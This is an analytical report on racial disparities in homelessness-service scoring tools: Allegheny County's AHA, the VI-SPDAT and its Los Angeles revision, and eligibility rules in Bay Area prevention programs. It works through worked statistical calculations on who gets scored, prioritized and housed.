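Cheng and colleagues report that, among clients who took Alt-AHA, 30.0 percent of white clients and 15.4 percent of Black clients enrolled. Together with each group's overall enrollment rate and the share that took Alt-AHA, these figures imply that the enrollment rate among clients who did not take it was (23.3 − 0.245 × 30.0) / 0.755 = 21.1 percent for white clients and (19.5 − 0.118 × 15.4) / 0.882 = 20.0 percent for Black clients.

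| After the change | White clients | Black clients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took Alt-AHA | 24.5% | 11.8% | 12.7 points |
| Enrolled, of those who took Alt-AHA | 30.0% | 15.4% | 14.6 points |
| Enrolled, of those with only an AHA score | 21.1% | 20.0% | 1.1 points |
| Enrolled, of all clients | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points |

Clients with only an AHA score made up about 82 percent of the two groups on average, so the 1.1-point gap among them accounts for about 0.9 points of the total gap. The other 2.9 points, or roughly three-quarters of the total, come from Alt-AHA, partly because white clients took Alt-AHA more often and partly because those who took it enrolled at a higher rate.

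The exact share is uncertain because the paper's figures are not fully consistent. Its table lists 135 Black clients who took Alt-AHA, but no whole number of people is 15.4 percent of 135, the reported enrollment rate for Black clients. Both enrollment rates fit the smaller group whose Alt-AHA score was the higher of their two scores and was therefore used (67 of 223 white clients and 14 of 91 Black clients). The paper's text gives the size of this group as 370, but the table implies about 314. If the rates describe that group, Alt-AHA accounts for a little over 60 percent of the gap instead of three-quarters.

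On either reading, most of the gap arose in a small part of the system, and the evidence there is limited. There were only 14 enrollments among the 91 Black clients, so a few different decisions would have changed the rate noticeably.

### Do disability, chronic homelessness and veteran status explain it?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to Alt-AHA and partly to eligibility. After the change, 38.6 percent of white clients were chronically homeless, 93.9 percent reported a disability, and 6.4 percent were veterans. Among Black clients, the figures were 35.4, 91.0, and 7.8 percent, respectively.

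These differences barely affect the AHA score. The study includes a regression that estimates how the score varies with each characteristic, holding the others constant. Multiplying each estimate by the difference between the groups, as in the formula for a points table, gives each characteristic's contribution to the score gap:

| | Black share minus white share | Difference in AHA score | Contribution |
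|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | −2.9 points | +1.86 | −0.05 |
| Chronic homelessness | −3.2 points | +0.64 | −0.02 |
| Veteran status | +1.4 points | −0.58 | −0.01 |
| Total | | | −0.08 |

Together, the three characteristics lower Black clients' average score by about 0.1 point, or 0.11 using the shares from before the change. Black clients' actual average was 0.5 points higher than white clients' after the change, so other features raised it by more than these three lowered it. The calculation is approximate because its inputs come from slightly different samples. The regression covers both periods and leaves out everyone who took Alt-AHA, while the group shares include them and cover one period at a time. The estimates are also associations, not weights in the AHA, which has no direct input for any of the three.

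Veterans may score lower partly because the county's health data cover only care that Medicaid or the county pays for. A stay in a veterans' hospital would not appear in those data.

Eligibility could still affect who gets housed after scoring. About 37 percent of clients were chronically homeless, and 21 percent of all clients enrolled. If the county had housed only chronically homeless people and had treated them all alike, about 58 percent of them would have enrolled. Multiplying that rate by the 3.2-point difference between the groups' rates of chronic homelessness gives a service gap of 1.8 points, just under half of the actual gap.

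Disability cannot add to that figure, because every chronically homeless single adult already has a disability. A preference for veterans would reduce the gap, since more Black clients were veterans. The county also housed many people who were not chronically homeless, so the true contribution is probably smaller. It could be larger only if eligibility interacts with another factor, for example if chronically homeless white clients also had higher scores than chronically homeless Black clients.

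The study's regressions also suggest that differences in eligibility explain only a small part of the racial gap. Among clients with only an AHA score, adding demographics and eligibility criteria raises the pseudo-R², a measure of how well a model fits the data, from 0.03 to 0.28, so these characteristics matter a great deal to who gets housed. But the coefficient for race changes only from −0.19 to −0.15, which means Black clients' odds of enrolling were 17 percent lower than white clients' before the adjustment and 14 percent lower after it. If differences in eligibility explained the gap, the coefficient should have moved close to zero.

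This test has two weaknesses. Adding strong predictors to a logistic regression, which models yes-or-no outcomes, tends to enlarge the other coefficients, so the small change may understate how much eligibility explains. Also, about 70 percent of the assessments in this regression predate the AHA, so the result mainly describes the old system.

Most of the later gap arose among clients who took Alt-AHA, but that sample has only 399 assessments. In it, Black clients' odds of enrolling were a little under half of white clients' odds. After the researchers adjusted for scores, data quality, demographics, eligibility and timing, Black clients' odds were still about half, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a quarter of white clients' odds to slightly more than equal. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the result loses statistical significance mostly because the estimate becomes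 less precise, not because the gap clearly shrinks, and they call the evidence "borderline".

This regression does show one effect of eligibility. The researchers had to drop 28 clients who did not report a disability, because none of them had enrolled. Disability was close to a requirement for this group, but more than nine in ten clients of each race reported one, so it could not have produced a large racial gap by itself.

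Eligibility therefore explains some of the gap, but the published figures do not show that it is the main cause. They also do not explain why white clients who took Alt-AHA did so much better than Black clients who took it. White clients had a higher average Alt-AHA score (6.1, compared with 5.1), and the difference in outcomes is no longer statistically significant among clients with equal scores. However, the sample is so small that this is weak evidence that scores explain the difference.

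### The pandemic and the researchers' ties to the tool

The county launched the AHA on August 28, 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A state stay-at-home order covered the county from March to late September. During the order, the county changed its programs to reduce homelessness, and enrollment rose for both groups. The racial gap narrowed briefly after the launch and widened again in 2021, but Cheng and colleagues found none of these changes statistically significant.

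A comparison of the periods before and after August 2020 measures the combined effect of the new tool and the pandemic. The share of clients who were chronically homeless also rose by about 10 percentage points in both groups. Jail bookings and emergency room visits fell during the pandemic, which lowered the values of some of the AHA's most important features. The county updated the model in November 2020 to restore its accuracy. These changes make it hard to isolate the AHA's effect on the overall gap. They are less of a problem for the finding about Alt-AHA, which compares clients within the same period.

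The researchers also had ties to the tool, which they disclose. Rhema Vaithianathan led the AHA's development, Alexandra Chouldechova advised on its methods, and Cameron Drayton had been an intern for the county. The county reviewed the manuscript but could not block it. The tool's developers would not have wanted the main result, that the racial gap persisted. Their ties are more of a concern for the explanation, which attributes the problem mostly to factors outside the AHA, although Vaithianathan's team also built Alt-AHA.

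The county's public statements are more favorable. Its web page *Allegheny Housing Assessment* describes the AHA as "far more accurate and equitable" than the earlier tool and says the county will seek an independent evaluation in early 2021. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), which the county has since updated, states that the model "has been shown to improve equity in the allocation of housing resources". That is a fair description of the scores, but Cheng and colleagues did not find the same improvement in the housing decisions. The page's publication list includes the 2020 audit but no later outside evaluation.

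### The 2025 version

In the 2025 version of the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), a new prediction of future homelessness makes up half of the score. The update's methodology report, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), describes a second model that predicts which clients the county will assign to housing.

The county needed this model because housing may prevent the events that the AHA predicts. If the training data included high-risk clients who got an apartment and stayed out of jail, the AHA would give similar clients lower risk scores. The county therefore trained the new AHA only on people who had not received housing, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people who had received it.

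The assignment model uses the year, the client's scores, chronic homelessness, membership in any priority group and the caseworker's identity. The county trained it on 27,709 assessments, of which about 13 percent led to housing. Given one client who was assigned housing and one who was not, it ranks the first higher 88 percent of the time. Among the 10 percent of clients it ranked highest, 56 percent got housing.

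Decisions in Allegheny County can be predicted fairly well from a handful of facts that do not include race. A racial gap is still possible, because those facts may differ by race and the model makes many errors. The county could learn more by comparing predicted and actual assignments for Black and white clients. If Black clients received housing less often than the model predicted, the listed facts would not fully explain the gap. The caseworker's identity should also be examined, but the report does not give the importance of each feature.

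What the county did publish is the racial make-up of the top scorers, and the update hardly changed it:

| | Previous version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Single people who score 10: Black | 52% | 53% |
| Single people who score 10: white | 45% | 46% |
| Families who score 7 to 10: Black | 58% | 56% |
| Families who score 7 to 10: white | 40% | 43% |

The county chose these cutoffs because the people who meet them are the most likely to get housing. Its web page gives slightly different figures for everyone who scores 10, with Black clients going from 46 to 50 percent and white clients from 48 to 49 percent. Both sets of figures compare scores, and the methodology report contains no enrollment rates by race. The AHA already gave Black and white clients similar scores in 2020, but the service gap persisted.

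The update may also have made the two assessments harder to compare. The county still describes Alt-AHA as a model of the three original harms, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that its AUC for future homelessness is 55 percent, barely better than chance. If staff still use the higher of the two scores, they are now comparing an AHA score that depends heavily on future homelessness with an Alt-AHA score that hardly predicts it. The department expects to lack the data for an AHA score in only about 5 percent of cases, which would limit the effect, but the centre's 2020 estimate of that share was too low.

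The 2025 version may not be race-blind. The department says in its January 2026 FAQ that the model's data include "age and gender, but not race", but the methodology report published the same month lists race and ethnicity among 30 demographic features the county considered for the new models.

The report also gives the number of features that each model kept from those considered. The homelessness model, which determines half of the score, kept 29 of the 30 demographic features. If race and ethnicity were both among the 30, that model must have kept at least one of them. The other three models kept between 25 and 27, so they could have dropped both.

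One of the two documents must be wrong or badly worded. The department may have carried the answer about race over from an earlier edition, or the table may describe the fields in the county's database instead of the inputs to the models. Allegheny County DHS describes the same update on its web page but doesn't say whether race is an input. The version that Cheng and colleagues studied left race out, so their findings do concern a race-blind score. In 2020, the centre published the name of every feature in the AHA, and a similar list for the 2025 models would show whether they use race.

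## Why did a survey that ignores race rank white applicants higher?

White applicants scored higher on the VI-SPDAT because they more often gave the answers that earn points. Researchers have found this difference in several places, but its cause is less clear. White applicants may have been in greater need, more willing to describe it, or more likely to have a diagnosis to report. The questions may also have measured need less accurately for other groups.

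### How answers become points

The consulting firm OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions released the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) in 2013. A case manager reads the questions aloud, and the answers add up to one point for each of 16 components. Adults aged 60 or over get an extra point, so scores run from 0 to 17.

Under the developers' scoring guide, a score of 0 to 3 leads to no housing, 4 to 7 to an assessment for rapid rehousing, and 8 or more to an assessment for permanent supportive housing (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019, *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*). The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which coordinates homelessness services there, counts only scores of 12 or more as high priority.

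Suppose a 47-year-old woman named Denise takes the survey in Los Angeles:

| What Denise tells the case manager | Component | Points |
|---|---|---|
| She sleeps in a tent | Sleeping place | 1 |
| She has been homeless for two years | Length of homelessness | 1 |
| In six months she has had two emergency room visits and one ambulance ride | Emergency service use | 0 |
| Someone beat her up last winter | Risk of harm | 1 |
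| She owes a former landlord money | Money management | 1 |
| She has no regular activities that she enjoys | Daily activity | 1 |
| She became homeless when she left an abusive partner | Social relationships; abuse and trauma | 2 |
| She has chronic lung disease | Physical health | 1 |
| She once lost an apartment because of her drinking | Substance use | 1 |
| Depression makes it hard for her to live alone | Mental health | 1 |
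| The three answers above, in combination | Tri-morbidity | 1 |
| She has stopped taking a prescribed drug | Medications | 1 |
| She has no legal trouble, nobody exploits her, and she can look after herself | Three other components | 0 |
| Total | | 12 |

The emergency point requires four contacts in six months with services such as emergency rooms, ambulances and the police. Denise has had three, so she doesn't get it. She gets two points for leaving her partner because two questions cover it. If she doesn't mention her drinking, she loses two points, one for substance use and one for having all three health problems. Her score falls to 10, and she is no longer high priority.

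### The gap in Los Angeles

The Markup, a nonprofit news organization, used a public records request to obtain the survey results. As The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* explains, its reporters left out families and analyzed 139,931 assessments from January 2016 to October 2022. White people were the most likely to score as high priority, both on the adult survey and on a version for people under 25:

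| Scored as high priority | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2016–2022 | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Adults, 2021 | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Young people, 2021 | 67% | 56% | 46% |

Every component contributed to the gap, because Black adults were less likely than white adults to earn the point on each one. The largest difference was in substance use, where 35 percent of white adults and 24 percent of Black adults got the point. The next largest were in physical health (8 percentage points), mental health (7) and emergency service use (7). Each component is worth one point, so these four differences add 0.11 + 0.08 + 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.33 points to the gap in average scores. Among young people, the largest difference was in mental health, where 45 percent of white respondents and 30 percent of Black respondents got the point.

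The Markup also ran regressions that adjusted for the year, the part of the county, gender, veteran status and whether an adult was 60 or older. The gaps shrank slightly but remained, so they probably did not arise because, say, more white people took the survey in years when everyone scored higher. But the regressions included no independent measure of need, so they cannot show whether the scores were wrong.

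Wilkey and colleagues had found a similar pattern among 18,793 single adults in and around Portland, Seattle and Roanoke, Virginia. Among white adults, 63.4 percent scored 8 or more, compared with 57.9 percent of all other adults. The report describes the other adults as 32 percent less likely to get a high score, but that is a misreading of an odds ratio. Based on the raw shares, they were about 9 percent less likely.

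Combining the groups also hides differences between them. Native American adults had the highest average score (10.8), ahead of white adults (9.2) and Black adults (8.4). Among families in the same communities, Wilkey and colleagues found no significant racial difference in the share scoring 8 or more.

### Were white applicants in greater need?

White people who become homeless may be sicker, on average, than Black people who do. Black people make up about 9 percent of Los Angeles County's population but 30 percent of its homeless population. If discrimination in housing and employment makes many otherwise healthy Black people homeless, illness and addiction will be less common among homeless Black people than among homeless white people, and an accurate survey will give them lower scores. The slightly higher rates of later hospital use among white clients in Allegheny County offer some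 support for this idea.

The best test in Los Angeles is *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR), a 2023 study from the USC Center for AI in Society by researchers at USC and UCLA. They matched 71,747 assessments from 2015 to 2018 with two years of county records and looked for any of several harmful events: an emergency or inpatient visit to a county hospital, a psychiatric crisis, a jail booking or probation, a substance use diagnosis, or death.

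The VI-SPDAT barely predicted these events, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.50 for random ranking. If scores follow a bell curve, people who later had an event scored on average only about 0.14 standard deviations higher than people who did not. The Markup's figures of 32 and 26 percent imply a larger gap between white and Black adults, about 0.18 standard deviations. So even if every white adult and no Black adult had later had an event, that difference in need would not fully explain the gap in scores.

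This rough calculation suggests that the kinds of need found in county records explain little of the gap. It doesn't rule out differences in needs that those records miss, such as untreated illness. The records can also be less complete for some groups, as a later section discusses.

### Who tells a case manager about their drinking?

Black applicants may have had the same problems as white applicants but reported fewer of them. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* describes Chantel Jones, a Black woman who lived in a shelter on skid row. The first time she took the survey, she scored too low for housing. A couple of years later, she took it again with a case manager she trusted more. She said more about her drinking and mental health, scored higher, and eventually moved into a studio apartment.

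Dennis Culhane, a professor of social policy at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Markup that Black people may be more hesitant to describe their history with doctors or the police. Some questions ask people to admit to a crime, such as selling prescription drugs. In a 2020 survey by the CESTTRR researchers, more than two-thirds of 45 service providers in Los Angeles said the sensitivity of the questions was a serious problem, and about half said the same of clients' trust.

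None of this shows that Black applicants withhold more than white applicants do. Wilkey and colleagues note that the research they reviewed on underreporting had not examined race directly. The component gaps offer indirect support for that idea, since the largest was in substance use, which people have good reason to hide. But the next largest was in physical health, where stigma is a less obvious explanation.

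Case managers also influence the answers. Evelin Montoya, who matches people to vacancies in Los Angeles, told The Markup that some case managers are "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". If white clients were more likely to have a case manager who inflated scores, they would score higher even if both groups were equally open in their answers.

Researchers could test for underreporting by comparing the hospital visits and jail stays people report with official records, separately for each racial group. They could do much of this with the records linked for CESTTRR.

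### Diagnoses and badly fitting questions

Some questions give points only to people who have seen a doctor. For example, the survey asks whether people are not taking a drug that a doctor told them to take, and someone whose illness was never diagnosed has to answer no. In Wilkey and colleagues' data, the odds of earning the medications point were 21 percent lower for non-white adults than for white adults. Unequal access to care, which the study did not measure, could explain this, but so could reluctance to answer yes, because the same component asks about selling medication.

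But non-white adults were more likely to earn the point on three components: sleeping outdoors, lacking meaningful daily activities, and being unable to meet basic needs such as washing. None of these requires a diagnosis or an admission of drug use or crime. This pattern fits both explanations, but it did not hold in Los Angeles, where Black adults scored lower than white adults on every component.

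A question can also suit one group's circumstances better than another's. Wilkey and colleagues point to the question about whether a broken relationship, or eviction caused by family or friends, led to a person's homelessness. They suggest that Black people may have closer family networks and be less willing to blame relatives. This is plausible, but their data show no statistically significant racial difference on that component.

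They also report that most components predict a high total more strongly for white adults than for others. Every component adds one point regardless of race, so the difference must come from how the answers combine.

A 2020 study by Courtney Cronley looked at women who said abuse or trauma had caused their homelessness. According to a summary by the USC Center for AI in Society, Black and white women were similarly likely to report such experiences, but white women had higher total scores. The gap must therefore have come largely from other questions.

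The strongest evidence that the choice of questions matters comes from CESTTRR, which compared the scores of people who all later had a harmful event. It scaled each score from 0 to 1 and calculated the average distance below 1, E[1 − p | Y = 1], where p is the scaled score and Y = 1 means that the event occurred. A higher figure means that the tool gave these people lower scores. The figure was 5.9 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people.

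The researchers then gave the same answers new weights, chosen only to predict the events accurately, and the gap fell to 2.2 points. More than half of the gap on this measure therefore depended on how the survey weighted the answers. Reluctance to answer openly, unequal access to care and real differences in need could all have contributed to the rest.

### Did the score gap affect who got housing?

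LAHSA spokesperson Christopher Yee acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" in the assessment system. But Yee told The Markup that, according to the CESTTRR researchers, these effects "were not actually reflected in housing placements".

Scores affected housing placements. Montoya said matchers start with people who score 17, then move to 16 and 15. In The Markup's data, more than 33 percent of adults who scored 17 were waiting to move into housing they had been matched with, compared with less than 9 percent of those who scored 11. Petry and colleagues (2021) found that placements for homeless young people closely followed the survey's recommendations. Black people's lower scores should therefore have reduced their chances of placement, unless something else offset the effect.

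For Black clients, CESTTRR largely supports the agency. They accounted for 47.5 percent of the assessments in the study's test sample and 51 percent of people placed in supportive housing between January 2016 and October 2018. The study doesn't identify what offset their lower scores. Eligibility rules and case managers' advocacy may have helped, and 14 percent of people placed in supportive housing in the year to June 2020 got it without a score.

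The evidence is weaker for other groups. A separate analysis in the study implies that at least one minority group received supportive housing at a rate no higher than that of white people. LAHSA's 2018 report found Latino people slightly underrepresented in permanent housing.

Yee's reply also concerns only the service gap. If the survey understated Black clients' needs, a system that treated people with equal needs equally might have housed even more of them. Disparities can also appear after people are housed. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros et al., 2025) cites a LAHSA committee's finding that Black clients received supportive housing at equal or higher rates than other groups but returned to homelessness much more often.

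In Los Angeles, Black clients scored lower than white clients on the survey, but there was no matching gap in supportive housing placements. After Allegheny County replaced the survey, Black and white clients had similar scores, but Black clients received services at a lower rate.

### How researchers rewrote the survey

OrgCode announced in December 2020 that communities should phase out the VI-SPDAT. Allegheny County had already switched to government records, but the CESTTRR researchers kept the survey format. They worked with an advisory board of about 20 people, most of whom had been homeless.

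The researchers chose the questions using LASSO, the method behind Allegheny's model, and allowed only positive weights. They also turned questions about frequency into yes-or-no questions. The first version kept 9 of the 35 questions, which community members thought was too few. The researchers then refitted the model on 1,000 random resamples of the data and kept every question that received a weight at least once, which gave them 19. The additional questions made little difference to accuracy or the racial gaps.

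Most answers on the revised survey earn one point. Going more than three months without stable housing earns three, and a recent detention of more than 24 hours earns five. The model originally gave detention 14 points, which the researchers thought looked out of proportion. They lowered it after checking that the tool stayed accurate and the racial gaps stayed small. Detention counts for so much partly because jail bookings are one of the events the tool predicts.

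The researchers also changed some of the training data to narrow the gaps further. In the group the model favored, they relabeled the lowest-risk people who had an event as not having had one, and in the disadvantaged group, they relabeled the highest-risk people who had no event as having had one. The finished survey is race-blind, but the researchers used race to set its points.

| | VI-SPDAT | New weights, accuracy only | Revised tool |
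|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Average distance below 1, white | 54% | 55% | 61% |
| Average distance below 1, Black | 60% | 58% | 61% |
| Average distance below 1, Latino | 57% | 55% | 61% |
| Black–white gap | 5.9 points | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Latino–white gap | 3.2 points | −0.4 points | 0.2 points |

The averages in the table cover only people who later had an event. The gap narrowed from 5.9 to 0.7 points mainly because the average for white people rose. The averages depend on how each tool spreads its scores, so this rise doesn't mean that the revised tool is worse at finding vulnerable white people. The smaller gap may also overstate the improvement if the new scores are bunched more closely together.

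The researchers therefore also tested cutoffs and recommended giving priority for supportive housing to people who score 17 or more, the cutoff with the smallest racial differences in missed cases. Only about 5 percent of past clients would have reached that score. A cutoff that high misses most vulnerable people in every group, so the groups' miss rates can't differ much.

The gain in accuracy was modest. Among the highest-scoring 10 percent of people, 57 percent later had an event, compared with 49 percent under the VI-SPDAT. A model that also used county records reached an AUC of 0.83, so using only a short survey loses a lot of predictive power.

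The advisory board reworded most of the questions to make them clearer and less threatening. The old survey asked whether drinking or drug use had got people "kicked out" of a home or program, while the new one asks whether they believe it "may have created barriers" to housing. Case managers now assure people that they will not be punished for answering yes to certain questions, and offer an interviewer of the same race, gender or sexual orientation. The researchers also advise against giving the survey at a first meeting.

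Nobody yet knew whether these changes would lead people to disclose more. The accuracy figures all come from answers to the old questions. In a pilot with 49 clients, 90 percent said the new wording gave a good picture of their experience of homelessness. But the researchers did not keep the clients' answers, so the pilot cannot show whether Black clients disclosed more than before.

### What Los Angeles uses in 2026

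By April 2026, Los Angeles was training staff to use a 19-question replacement for the adult VI-SPDAT, according to the notice *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*. The LA HAT also assesses the risk of "adverse events", so it is almost certainly the CESTTRR tool or a close descendant.

Johnston and colleagues report that LAHSA now uses the score to help decide who is eligible for supportive housing rather than to rank applicants. LAHSA also took over matching from regional staff in July 2024. According to LAHSA, HUD announced in June 2026 that it would suspend all funding to the agency. In July, the county took over direct management of the county-funded contracts that LAHSA had run (Los Angeles County, *LA County Successfully Completes Transition of County-Funded Homeless Services Contracts*, 2026).

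The cutoff may matter as much as the questions. In its *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025), the Los Angeles City Council asks whether a recent reduction in the score threshold had helped fill vacant supportive housing. The report does not name the tool or the threshold. The CESTTRR researchers found that, with the revised tool, racial differences in missed cases grew as the cutoff fell below 17. A lower cutoff could therefore fill units faster but bring back some of the gap that the revision removed.

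## How do eligibility rules create a gap that the score does not show?

If one racial group meets an eligibility rule less often than another, its members are proportionally less likely to receive the service, even if the two groups' scores are identical.

### How a rule multiplies each group's chance

Let E = 1 if a person meets the rule and, as before, D = 1 if they receive the service. Only people who meet the rule can be served, so:

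P(D = 1 | R) = P(E = 1 | R) × P(D = 1 | E = 1, R)

A group member's chance of being served is the group's eligibility rate multiplied by the chance of service among its eligible members. If eligible people in both groups have the same distribution of scores, a program that picks the highest scorers will serve the same share of each group's eligible members. The ratio of the two groups' chances of service then equals the ratio of their eligibility rates.

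Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people with identical scores apply for 400 places in a program that accepts only chronically homeless people. If they qualify at the rates Cheng and colleagues found after Allegheny County adopted the AHA (38.6 percent of white and 35.4 percent of Black clients), 386 white and 354 Black applicants are eligible. The program can serve 54 percent of them, or about 209 white and 191 Black applicants. Black applicants are therefore about 92 percent as likely as white applicants to get a place (35.4/38.6).

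A more accurate score would not change that figure. It would pick different people out of the 740 who are eligible, but roughly the same number from each group. The order of the steps makes no difference either. The agency would serve the same 400 people whether it checked eligibility first and scored only those 740, or scored all 2,000 and skipped the ineligible ones. But an agency that screens first may keep no record of the other 1,260, which makes the gap much harder to find.

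The calculation depends on the scores of eligible people, which can differ between groups even when the scores of all applicants match. For example, if chronically homeless Black applicants scored higher than chronically homeless white applicants, the gap would shrink or reverse. An auditor therefore needs to compare scores within the eligible group as well as overall.

In Allegheny County, Black clients enrolled in housing programs at 84 percent of the rate for white clients. Even a strict chronic-homelessness rule, which the county did not have, would lower that ratio only to 92 percent. Something else would have to lower it from 92 to 84 percent, a further factor of 0.91.

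The 92 percent figure is also uncertain because it comes from about 1,100 assessments in each group, and a 3.2-point difference in samples of that size could be due to chance. In the larger sample from before the AHA, 29.8 percent of white clients and 25.2 percent of Black clients were chronically homeless, a ratio of 85 percent. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

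### Chronic homelessness

Federal record-keeping rules generally require clients to prove chronic homelessness with outside evidence, such as shelter records or an outreach worker's letter, for at least nine of the twelve months. The client can vouch for the other three. One documented contact normally covers a whole calendar month. A man living in a tent that no outreach worker visits does not build up this evidence automatically, as he would if he slept in a shelter.

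*The 2024 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report (AHAR) to Congress* (De Sousa and Henry, 2024) reports that 152,585 individuals were chronically homeless on one night in January 2024, or 30 percent of all homeless individuals. Individuals here are people who are not homeless as part of a family with children. The report's tables give no racial breakdown of chronically homeless individuals. The January 2025 total was slightly higher, at 155,750, according to *HUD 2025 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report Finds First Reduction in Overall Homelessness* (Gonzalez Rice and Calabro, 2026).

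The 2024 tables show where people of each race were sleeping, which allows a rough estimate of chronic homelessness by race. About 39 percent of individuals living outdoors or in vehicles were chronically homeless, compared with 21 percent of those in shelters. White individuals were more likely to be unsheltered (55 percent, against 39 percent of Black individuals). If the rates of chronic homelessness in each setting were the same for both races, about 31 percent of white individuals and 28 percent of Black individuals would be chronically homeless. The Black rate would then be 91 percent of the white rate, close to the ratio in Allegheny County. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, Black people in shelters had been homeless for longer than white people in shelters.

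Black individuals are more often in shelters, so their time homeless should be easier to document. This may offset some of the difference, but how much is unknown.

The criterion is also less strict nationally than in the example above. Communities reserve about 40 percent of supportive housing beds for chronically homeless people, and the number of reserved beds fell by 10 percent between 2023 and 2024.

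### Disability

To document a disability, a client needs a statement from a licensed professional who can diagnose and treat the condition, confirmation from the Social Security Administration, or proof of disability payments. Intake staff may record a disability they observe, but they must obtain one of these documents within 45 days. Someone with severe depression who has never seen a doctor may need supportive housing but have no way yet to document the disability. If access to care differs by race, the ability to document a disability will too.

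In Allegheny County, more than nine in ten clients of each race reported a disability. If a rule required one, Black clients would be 97 percent as likely as white clients to receive service. The gap would be small because most people in every group would qualify. When 91 percent of one group qualifies, members of another group can be at most 10 percent more likely to qualify.

The groups' pass rates could be much further apart in a population where only about half of people qualify. HUD's *2022 AHAR Appendices* count 544,945 adults and household heads with a disability among people who used shelters that year, and 500,314 without one. These totals combine all races and include parents in family shelters, who may be healthier than the single adults in Allegheny County.

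### Veteran status

Veterans can usually prove their status with discharge papers or through the Department of Veterans Affairs. The national count includes anyone who served on active duty, but some programs also consider the type of discharge.

De Sousa and Henry report that veterans made up 5 percent of homeless adults in January 2024, but that 28 percent of supportive housing beds were reserved for veterans and their families.

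Veterans make up about 7.8 percent of white homeless individuals and 7.1 percent of Black homeless individuals. These rates, calculated by dividing the number of homeless veterans of each race by the number of homeless individuals of that race, are approximate because a few veterans are homeless with their children. Nearly all the difference arises in shelters, where the rates are 10.3 percent for white people and 7.9 percent for Black people. Among people living outdoors, they are 5.9 and 5.8 percent. The shelter figures include transitional housing, which has about 11,000 beds for veterans, so part of the difference may reflect who had already obtained one of those beds.

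The pattern is reversed in Allegheny County, where 7.8 percent of Black clients and 6.4 percent of white clients are veterans. The difference is small enough to be chance, although it also appears in data from before the AHA.

A preference for veterans can therefore help Black clients in one place and hurt them in another. Suppose reserved beds give veterans a 70 percent chance of housing, and everyone else has a 16 percent chance. With Allegheny County's shares of veterans, 20.2 percent of Black clients and 19.5 percent of white clients would be housed. With the national shares, the figures would be 19.8 and 20.2 percent.

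### When criteria pull in opposite directions

A program's overall effect depends on how it combines its criteria. The table uses Allegheny County's figures from after the change. The last two rows assume that veterans are as likely as other clients of the same race to be chronically homeless.

| Who qualifies | White clients | Black clients | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
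| People with a disability | 93.9% | 91.0% | 97% |
| Chronically homeless people | 38.6% | 35.4% | 92% |
| Veterans | 6.4% | 7.8% | 122% |
| Chronically homeless people or veterans | 42.5% | 40.4% | 95% |
| Chronically homeless veterans | 2.5% | 2.8% | 112% |

If a program for chronically homeless people also accepted all veterans, the gap would narrow, from 92 to 95 percent. A program that required both chronic homelessness and veteran status would favor Black clients, but too few people would qualify for it to change the county's overall service gap much.

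The combined effect of two requirements is the ratio of pass rates for the first, multiplied by the ratio for the second among people who have already met the first. The chronic-homelessness rule already includes a disability, so combining it with a disability requirement leaves the ratio at 92 percent. Multiplying the two overall ratios, 0.97 × 0.92, would incorrectly give 89 percent.

### Who gets through each stage in the Bay Area

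Eligibility rules can also raise Black applicants' share of a service. Klingmann and Gross (2026), in *Serving Highest Needs*, studied 54,769 applications to six homelessness prevention programs in the San Francisco Bay Area, which mainly pay overdue rent. The first page of the application screens out people whose income is too high (usually above half of the area's median), who live outside the area, or who report no recent hardship. The rest answer 14 to 20 questions and earn points for circumstances such as living without a lease.

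Each program sets a score threshold based on its budget. Applicants are "prioritized", meaning they can receive help, if they score above the threshold or have been homeless in the past two years. Caseworkers then contact these applicants, check their documents and decide what to pay.

| Stage | Black share |
|---|---|
| Low-income renters who spend over half their income on rent | 21% |
| Applicants | 39% |
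| Prioritized applicants | 43% |
| Prioritized applicants who were paid | about 44% |

The last figure is an estimate from the published payment rates. It leaves out 5,941 people who were paid without reaching the threshold, most of them in San Francisco during the pandemic.

About 67 percent of Black applicants were prioritized, compared with roughly 57 percent of everyone else. If everyone who applied to a given program had had the same chance, about 60.5 percent of Black applicants would have been prioritized, almost exactly the overall rate. The gap must therefore come from Black applicants being prioritized at higher rates than other applicants within at least some programs, not from their applying to more generous ones.

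The automatic rule for recent homelessness explains only a small part of the difference. It covered 28 percent of Black applicants and about 17 percent of the others, but 84 percent of the people it covered had enough points to qualify anyway. If that share was similar in both groups, the rule added about 4.5 points to the Black rate and 2.7 to the rate for everyone else, which accounts for about 2 of the 10 points. The rest came from the scores, so in this case both the score and the eligibility rule made Black applicants more likely to qualify than other applicants.

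The final stage excludes more people, because those who qualify may move, change their phone number or stop responding. Among prioritized applicants, 60 percent of Hispanic and 47 percent of white applicants were paid, compared with 54 percent overall. In Oakland, recently homeless applicants were still hard to reach after being prioritized, and only 37 percent were paid, compared with 55 percent of other prioritized applicants.

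Nobody can measure the effect of the initial screen on its own. People who fail it never submit a full application, so the programs have no data on their race. The jump from 21 to 39 percent therefore reflects both who tried to apply and who passed the screen. Klingmann and Gross caution that the census data behind the 21 percent figure do not record past homelessness, which raises a person's risk and is more common among Black households. The low share of Asian applicants in San Francisco (17 percent, compared with 31 percent of struggling renters) could likewise reflect lower risk, or obstacles such as language and fear of contact with the government.

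### Lung cancer screening

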